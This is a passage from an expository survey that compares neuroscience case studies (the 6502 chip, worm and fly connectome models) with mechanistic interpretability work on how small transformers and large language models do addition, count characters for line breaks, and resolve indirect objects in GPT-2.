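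The chip is weaker evidence that anyone could find the path in an unfamiliar system. Its engineers chose the gates and registers before arranging transistors to make them, so they never had to discover the right units, whereas nobody chose the units inside a trained network. Jonas and Kording suggest that a theory telling researchers to look for an adder would have helped. They also suggest running a program that makes the chip repeat a single operation, so that disabling a transistor shows whether that operation needs it. They did not write such programs, because biologists have no equivalent for a living brain.

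### The worm's wiring diagram and what it leaves out

The hermaphrodite form of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published most of its *connectome*, the map of which neurons connect to which, in 1986 and later filled in the gaps, but they still couldn't work out from the map what a worm would do. According to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, researchers cannot predict from the physical connections how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

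In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while recording from the rest of the worm's head, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments on mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from chemical signals that neurons send outside their direct connections. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offers a draft map of one kind of this "wireless" signalling, which forms a dense network.

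Anderson was writing about people who know the laws that govern the parts, so the worm is not a clear example of his point. Worm biologists knew which neurons touch one another, but mostly did not know how strongly one neuron affects the next or what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Their difficulty shows that a wiring diagram is an incomplete description of the parts, and it leaves open what they could have predicted from a complete description. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* takes the similar view that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

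### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet simple models built from its wiring have worked surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons and the about 50 million synapses that connect them.

Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and incoming signals push it up or down and then fade. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. Let $v_i$ be the voltage of neuron $i$ above its resting value and $g_i$ the input it is receiving. Then

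$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - v_i}{20\text{ ms}}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{5\text{ ms}}.$$

When another neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse from that neuron to neuron $i$, or drops by the same amount if the other neuron is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 and took the rest from the connectome, from earlier measurements and models, and from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

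Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a trunk-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

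Next, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and compared what happened with the model's predictions:

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 95% of the types, but always answering "no" would have been correct for 87%, because most of these neurons don't trigger feeding. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that do trigger the movement. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this screen.

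Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed feeding but could not stop it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model also predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. Someone reading the wiring diagram by eye would probably expect both groups to activate it, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

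These predictions derive responses in new conditions from the parts, a kind of success that Anderson's argument makes seem unlikely. But the responses are fairly simple, and the model ignores hunger, learning and the wireless chemical signals that matter in the worm. It also handles inhibitory neurons badly, because it assumes that neurons are silent until something activates them, and switching on an inhibitory neuron can't quiet one that is already silent.

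The model may have succeeded partly because the fly's brain divides fairly cleanly into smaller circuits. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a simplified model of the brain in which stimulating one small group of neurons has little effect outside that group. Experiments have not yet established whether signals stay this contained in real brains.

### Wiring and task together

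Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring with knowledge of what the whole system does. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome left 734 quantities unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers set these by training the model to estimate how things move in video clips, with the techniques used to train AI models. They used no recordings of neural activity from flies.

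They trained 50 models in this way and compared the ten best at the task with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 types of neuron whose preference was known from experiments. The models also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that detect movement in particular directions.

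Both the wiring and the task training were necessary. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown quantities predicted the brightness preferences well but the direction preferences poorly. Models predicted neural activity poorly when they were trained on the same task but had only a coarse map of which types of neuron connect to which.

Even with both, the 50 models did not all work in the same way. In some, T4c neurons preferred upward movement, as they do in real flies. In others, they preferred downward movement or had no preference. The three groups had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the group that matched real flies did best by a small margin. Networks with the same wiring diagram and nearly the same performance can therefore differ inside, which is a problem for inferring a mechanism from behaviour.

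Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their approach on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, where they knew the neurons' true activity. When neurons had only 10% of the possible connections, a model given only which neurons connect predicted their activity with a correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the possible connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connections' strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case.

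### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a more modest claim. The fly's brain is Shiu and colleagues' model with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model attached, though what the fly sees hardly affects what it does.

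The virtual fly's walking is poor evidence that anyone can derive walking from neurons. The software that produces it had already learned to walk by imitating flies. Eon steers this software with a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain towards its body, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the movement. The company gives no measure of accuracy and says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

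In September 2026, researchers published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which earlier whole-brain maps lacked. Hobbyists soon made simulated fly brains "play" video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not link sensation to movement through the connectome. The simulated fly playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

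A more serious attempt followed in November. At a neuroscience conference, Mason McGill, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, presented a model that connects each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed activity similar to that of live flies making the same movements. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. The report includes no accuracy figures, so this model can't yet be compared with those of 2024.

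### Circuits and populations

Shiu and colleagues follow signals from neuron to neuron, which fits the Sherringtonian view of the brain. That view is named after Charles Sherrington, a British physiologist who studied reflexes.

The Hopfieldian view, which focuses on whole populations of neurons, is named after John Hopfield, an American physicist who in 1982 described a network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. One can picture each pattern as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and thinking as movement through that space. Researchers in representation engineering use this idea when they look for a direction that represents honesty.

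A four-unit version of Hopfield's network shows the appeal. Suppose it stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The connection between two units is +1 if their values in the pattern match and −1 if they differ. To update a unit, multiply each other unit's value by the connection to it, add the results and take the sign. If the network starts at (+1, −1, −1, −1), with an error in the second place, the second unit receives

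$$(+1)(+1) + (-1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) = 3,$$

so it switches to +1 and the network recovers the memory. It would do so even if someone cut any one of the second unit's connections, because the sum would still be 2. The memory belongs to the network as a whole, and no single connection holds it.

But Hopfield explained why such networks settle into stable patterns by starting from the rule that each unit follows. The model behind the Hopfieldian view is therefore an example of deriving a whole from its parts, though its connections are much simpler and more regular than those of a brain or a language model. The explanation of the fly's internal compass also combines the two views. Mineault describes a ring of neurons around which activity moves as the fly turns. This activity is a pattern across a population, and the connections between the neurons explain why it moves.

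### Promises from both directions

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn AI researchers that neuroscientists have already oversold both bottom-up and top-down approaches. Supporters of large brain-mapping projects expected detailed maps to lead to explanations of thinking, but Vilas and colleagues repeat another neuroscientist's verdict that these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". They give two reasons: a brain circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one step in a mental process, and researchers who say they have no theory still make unexamined assumptions when they decide which parts to study and which abilities to look for.

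Top-down work can mislead because several mechanisms may produce the same observation. A researcher who begins with a concept may find a pattern that fits it and stop looking, as someone could have done with the brightness-tuned transistors.

Vilas and colleagues recommend working in both directions at once, so that findings at one level narrow the search at another. They give the example of neuroscientists who had long known which brain circuits speech involves, but understood what each part does much better once they had a theory of the steps in processing speech. The fly vision models, which required both the wiring and the task, support this advice. The advice doesn't specify how much of each kind of work to do, so it is less helpful for deciding which to fund next.

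They also propose a stricter standard of evidence. Researchers should ask how likely a method is to show that a proposed mechanism is absent when it is absent. They can test this on a system whose design they know. Removing transistors one at a time did badly by this standard, because it suggested that some transistors were specific to particular games when none were.

### From brains and chips to language models

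The worm's main problem does not arise in artificial networks, because a language model's weights give the exact strength of every connection and there are no wireless signals to account for. The fly models' success offers only limited encouragement for circuit analysis, since Shiu and colleagues obtained their predictions by running a simulation, and anyone with the weights can already run a language model. Their later work was closer to circuit analysis, as they traced an unexpected result to three inhibitory neurons.

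The 6502 resembles a language model more closely than the fly brain does, because Jonas and Kording could record and change everything in it. Their results show that complete access does not guarantee understanding. But they studied only three start-up sequences and disabled only one transistor at a time. AI researchers can write prompts that require one particular computation, which is the control Jonas and Kording wished for. They can also copy activity from one run into another, as in the interchange interventions on networks that add numbers, to test what a component represents as well as whether the model's output depends on it.

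In other respects, a language model is harder to analyze than the chip. It has billions of weights where the chip has a few thousand transistors, its neurons often have several unrelated meanings, and other components sometimes take over the work of one that a researcher removes. There is also no blueprint to check the results against. Jonas and Kording could immediately dismiss the idea that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong because they knew how the chip works, whereas a similar mistake about a language model could go unnoticed for years. This is a good reason to try circuit analysis first on small networks that do arithmetic, where a proposed explanation is much easier to check.

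## Addition in a small network and in large language models

Arithmetic suits this kind of test because researchers know the right answers and can recognise a sensible way of reaching them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, then worked out its method from the weights.

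Adding modulo 113 means starting again from 0 when the count reaches 113, much as a clock starts again after 12. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71, which is normally 126 but here is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums quickly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

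### Adding by rotation

The trained network arranges the numbers around circles and adds them by rotating, as people do on a clock face when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. It uses five circles, which differ in how far apart neighbouring numbers are. On circle $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The five values of $k$ are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation has four steps:

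1. The first table of weights turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$
3. For every possible answer $c$, which sits at the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights compute
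$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma,$$
which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for any other.
4. The network adds up these scores over the five circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For the sum 55 + 71, the circle with $k = 14$ has 55 at 293.1 degrees and 71 at 286.7 degrees. These angles add up to 579.8 degrees, which is a full turn plus 219.8 degrees, the position of 13. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

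One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers lie very close to the right one. On the circle with $k = 14$, the number 21 is only about three degrees from 13. The other circles put the two further apart:

| Circle | Score for 13 | Score for 14 | Score for 21 | Score for 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=14$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| $k=35$ | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| $k=41$ | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
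| $k=42$ | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| $k=52$ | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

If the five circles count equally, as they do in this table, no wrong answer scores higher than 29 does.

### Putting the explanation in the network's place

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. They measured the effect on the network's loss, which is 0 if the network always assigns probability 1 to the right answer and about 4.7 if it assigns equal probability to all 113 numbers.

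| Change to the network | Loss on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on $a+b$ | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five circles in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of $a+b$ | 5.27 |

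Most of these substitutes did better than the original, probably because the discarded activity was mainly noise. The weighted sum of cosines has only five adjustable weights, yet it accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores (113 for each of 12,769 sums).

This is one of the most complete reconstructions of a trained network. The parts were heads, neurons and weights, the whole was the network's entire behaviour, and the explained version passed a substitution test at nearly every stage. The reconstruction also allows prediction from parts, though anyone who can add can predict the network's answers. A better test is whether the explanation predicts something people could not have guessed from the task.

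Nanda and colleagues tested how well earlier versions of the network, saved during training, did using only the five circles. This measure started to improve long before accuracy on unseen sums did. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only afterwards, while the network was losing the parts it had used for memorising. The researchers could see the gradual change behind this seemingly sudden new ability only because they knew which parts of the network to watch.

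But Nanda and colleagues found those parts by studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and correctly predicted new effects. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when researchers continue its training on too little data.

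Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method by noticing that the trained network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, and then looking for a reason. They did not deduce it from the rules of a transformer. Their work was the kind of analysis Anderson expected to be fruitful, followed by a successful synthesis.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that such networks can add in a different way from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. They called the earlier method the "clock" and the new one the "pizza", which works inside the circle instead of around its edge.

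The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 5, 2 + 4, 7 + 11 and 8 + 10 all give 6, and the halfway points of all four pairs lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the halfway point is on. This doesn't work for two numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The halfway point between 12 and 6 is the centre, where all the lines meet, so it gives no information about the answer.

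This weakness leaves a trace in the scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. In one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

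Zhong and colleagues could partly explain which method a network would learn. The clock method multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When the researchers gradually weakened attention, networks switched from the clock method to the pizza method, and wider networks switched sooner. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of the two.

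Many networks used neither method. Among the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on test sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. These figures include networks with deliberately weakened attention, so they don't show what standard training usually produces. Still, Anderson's point holds up well here, because someone who knew the task, the training data and every rule of the network could not easily have said which method it would learn.

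How different the clock and the pizza are depends on the level of description. Both begin with circles, and their scores differ by only one factor. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract method behind such networks. Yip and colleagues (2024) went into more detail and found that the neurons in a pizza network carry out a form of numerical integration, which estimates an area by adding up the areas of many strips (reported in Kantamneni and Tegmark, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025).

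An explanation at that level of detail could support a mathematical proof of how accurate a network is. Such a proof is unnecessary for addition modulo 113, because a computer can check all 12,769 sums. For a model with too many possible inputs to check, a proof would have to use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. It would also have to limit how much the unexplained part of the model could reduce accuracy, which is harder than showing in experiments that it usually doesn't. Even in Nanda and colleagues' network, no formula fitted 79 of the neurons well enough.

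### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and its neurons have many other uses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They replaced the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret and traced how the features affected one another on that prompt.

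The features form parallel paths. On one path, features that respond to numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums of roughly 92. On another, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which favours answers that end in 5. A path of intermediate precision narrows the size of the answer. Together, the paths activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

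Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for a pair such as 6 and 9 a *lookup table* feature, since it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. They also show why the model can't go straight from the inputs to the sum. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Let $f(x, y)$ be the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold when the model adds $x$ and $y$. Each number contributes separately to the total, so

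$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A detector for sums equal to 5 must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the detector would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which lookup table features provide.

The researchers checked the paths by reversing the activity of selected features. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model output 98 with high confidence, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model output 91. The experiments therefore support the division into paths more strongly than they support any exact account of what each path does.

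One prompt can't show how the model adds in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the connections among features that were active across all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Most of these connections made sense and followed the same pattern, from input features to lookup tables to sums. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model relies on several partial methods instead of one orderly procedure.

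### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how models represent numbers, then looked for the components that use those representations. They studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. On the same 10,000 sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Inside GPT-J, parts of the activity for successive numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The activity also drifts steadily in one direction as the numbers grow. A circle combined with a steady drift makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number as a point on a helix with four circles, one for each period. Nine quantities specify the point: a cosine and a sine for each circle, and the number itself for the drift.

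They propose that the models add using a form of the clock method. For 36 + 59, 6 and 9 add to 15 on the ten-step circle, which lands on 5. On the five-step circle, 1 and 4 add to 5, which lands on 0. The two-step circle shows that the sum is odd, and the hundred-step circle gives 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

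To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on two sums that differed in the first number and copied the activity for that number from the first run into the second. Copying all of it raised the score of the first sum's answer by 8.34. Copying only the part that fits the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the standard summary on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and rounding down, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

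They also fitted wave formulas to the inputs of the roughly 1% of neurons that matter most. With the formulas in place of the actual values, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had when it ran on those neurons alone. That is respectable for a large model, but much worse than in the small network, where the substitutions barely reduced performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark can show the helices for the two inputs and the helix for the sum, but they don't know how the neurons compute the sum's helix from the other two, which is the central step in their account. They suspect that the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this step. The evidence was also weaker in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

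### A bag of heuristics

A third group had already studied two of the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising sums or following a proper algorithm. Each heuristic is a simple rule that one neuron applies. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, one neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Many such neurons each raise the right answer's score a little, and together they usually make it the highest.

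Nikankin and colleagues found a set of heads and layers that preserved 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic when they replaced everything else with its average activity. For each of the four operations, they examined the 3,200 most important neurons and matched 91% of them to a heuristic from their list. A match required only that the neuron's strongest responses overlap sufficiently with those the heuristic predicts. They also compiled the list by looking at neurons, so it favours patterns people easily recognise.

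Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy, which had been 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums the heuristic applied to, and by less on other sums. More heuristics applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail when too few applied. In total, the heuristics pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer on the sums it got wrong. This describes the failures but does little to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

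### When sparse features shatter a rule

The helix and the lookup tables are hard to compare partly because the methods that reveal them detect different kinds of structure. Researchers train sparse features to reproduce a model's activity with only a few features active at a time. Nothing in this training preserves the shape of the underlying representation. Lindsey and colleagues warn that features can therefore "shatter" geometric structures, using addition as their example.

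On the ten-step circle, adding the angles works for every pair of last digits. A lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair, which makes 100 entries if order matters. Someone who has all 100 can reproduce every answer but still miss the general rule, because no single entry shows that 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 end in the same digit for the same reason.

Studying one prompt at a time makes this problem worse, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues compare the result to a record of the steps a program took in one run, as opposed to the program itself. Researchers found the trigonometric pattern by comparing activity across many numbers.

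This partly supports critics of bottom-up work, since a complete and accurate list of parts can make a system look more complicated than it is. The features may still describe the model accurately. A smooth helix also simplifies, and Ameisen and colleagues found important features that it does not capture, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

### Counting characters to break a line

Researchers at Anthropic connected the two kinds of description in a different counting task. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. It can't see the page, so it must count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this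 with prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the position in the line. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and neighbouring ranges overlap. When they averaged the model's activity at each of the 150 possible character counts, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variation. Each feature marks a place along this curve. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the current count lies between those two places.

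Describing the character counts as a curve made the next step much easier to understand. The possible line widths form a similar curve, and an attention head rotates one of the curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds whenever the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Described with features instead, the same operation is a large table of connections between count features and width features. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model combines several heads that rotate the curves by different amounts.

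Finally, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. The researchers drew such a boundary in just three dimensions, and it ranked a true line break above a non-break about 91% of the time.

Knowing the parts also led to a successful prediction. Some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Gurnee and colleagues expected that putting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, and it did. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the line break were related to code or were symbols that separate text. Someone who had studied only the model's behaviour would have had little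 reason to try "@@". However, the researchers predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size.

The order of discovery matters for the dispute between bottom-up and top-down research. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by looking for concepts they had chosen, and made little progress. They hadn't realised, for example, that the model keeps the line width separate from the current count, or that it stores the width only at the ends of lines. They identified the right quantities by studying the features, and then used the geometry to give a simpler account. They call the needless complexity of an account that stops at features a "complexity tax".

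They had no general method for avoiding this tax. Character counts have an obvious order, so the researchers knew what kind of curve to look for. They had no such guide for the steps that choose the next word, and described those steps only with features. Work on open models suggests that the features are not unique to Claude. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar position features in these models and adds that automatic labels often miss the features' role in counting. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models and reports a disagreement with Anthropic's results.

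### Whether the accounts of addition compete

Most of the apparent conflict over addition comes from conflating how a model stores numbers with what its neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the two-step circle, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be reading the drift along the helix. Haiku's last-digit path corresponds to the ten-step circle, and its rough-size paths correspond to the drift and the hundred-step circle. Ameisen and colleagues also regard the helix account as complementary to theirs.

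Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model uses a general rule to combine the two inputs in the middle of the calculation, while Nikankin and colleagues think it relies on many separate rules. The evidence doesn't settle this because nobody has isolated the step from two helices to one. Both could be right if many neurons with simple rules together approximate a rotation. An interchange test, like those on the networks that add three numbers, could help if it targeted the layers where the sum first appears.

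Larger scale made the explanations less complete. Researchers explained nearly everything in the small network, because it had only one task and training had removed most of what that task didn't need. In the large models, researchers explained only part of one ability. The helix account covers only numbers below 100 that fit into a single token. A model that splits numbers into separate digits, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, must also have some way of putting the digits back together.

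Yet GPT-J also arranges numbers in circles, even though it has more than 20,000 times as many weights as the network that adds modulo 113 and was trained on ordinary text. This supports the hope that patterns in the smallest transformers will recur in large ones. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark were looking for the clock when they found it, and the features that Ameisen and colleagues extracted from Haiku did not reveal it on their own.

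## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and circuits in sparse-trained models

Some language tasks, like addition, are simple enough that a person can explain how to solve them. For example, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It has to pick the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for all the attention heads involved in this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

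They tested the model on 100,000 such sentences, made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The right name scored higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

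### Twenty-six heads and their jobs

A person could solve the task by listing the names in order (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated people, then measured how far the right name's lead over the other name fell.

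| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

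At the word after the first "John", a previous token head records that "John" came just before. At the second "John", an induction head finds that record. The S-inhibition heads then pass on the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. The position has more influence on the name movers. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues gave them many different ones. The name was among a name mover's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

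The circuit does not explain what the neurons contribute. Removing any one layer of neurons other than the first still left the model doing well, but removing all the later neuron layers at once left it unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the right name's average lead in the whole model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be its average lead when only the heads in the circuit $C$ work normally and the other heads output their average activity on sentences about three unrelated people.

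The faithfulness test compares the circuit's performance with the model's. $F(C)$ was 0.46 below $F(M)$, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names.

A circuit can pass that test and still be only half of the explanation. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Someone who finds one has a perfectly faithful circuit and no idea that the other exists. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and asks whether

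$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small for every choice of $K$. In the imaginary model, removing the known circuit leaves nothing of $C$, while $M$ still works perfectly.

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test them all. The difference was small for the random sets that Wang and colleagues tried, and when they removed whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain why these sets mattered.

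The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. Each head passed, because removing it changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size once certain other heads were gone. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's lead, closer than the full circuit did. It was a worse explanation, since it was much easier to show that it was incomplete, but testing only faithfulness would have favored it.

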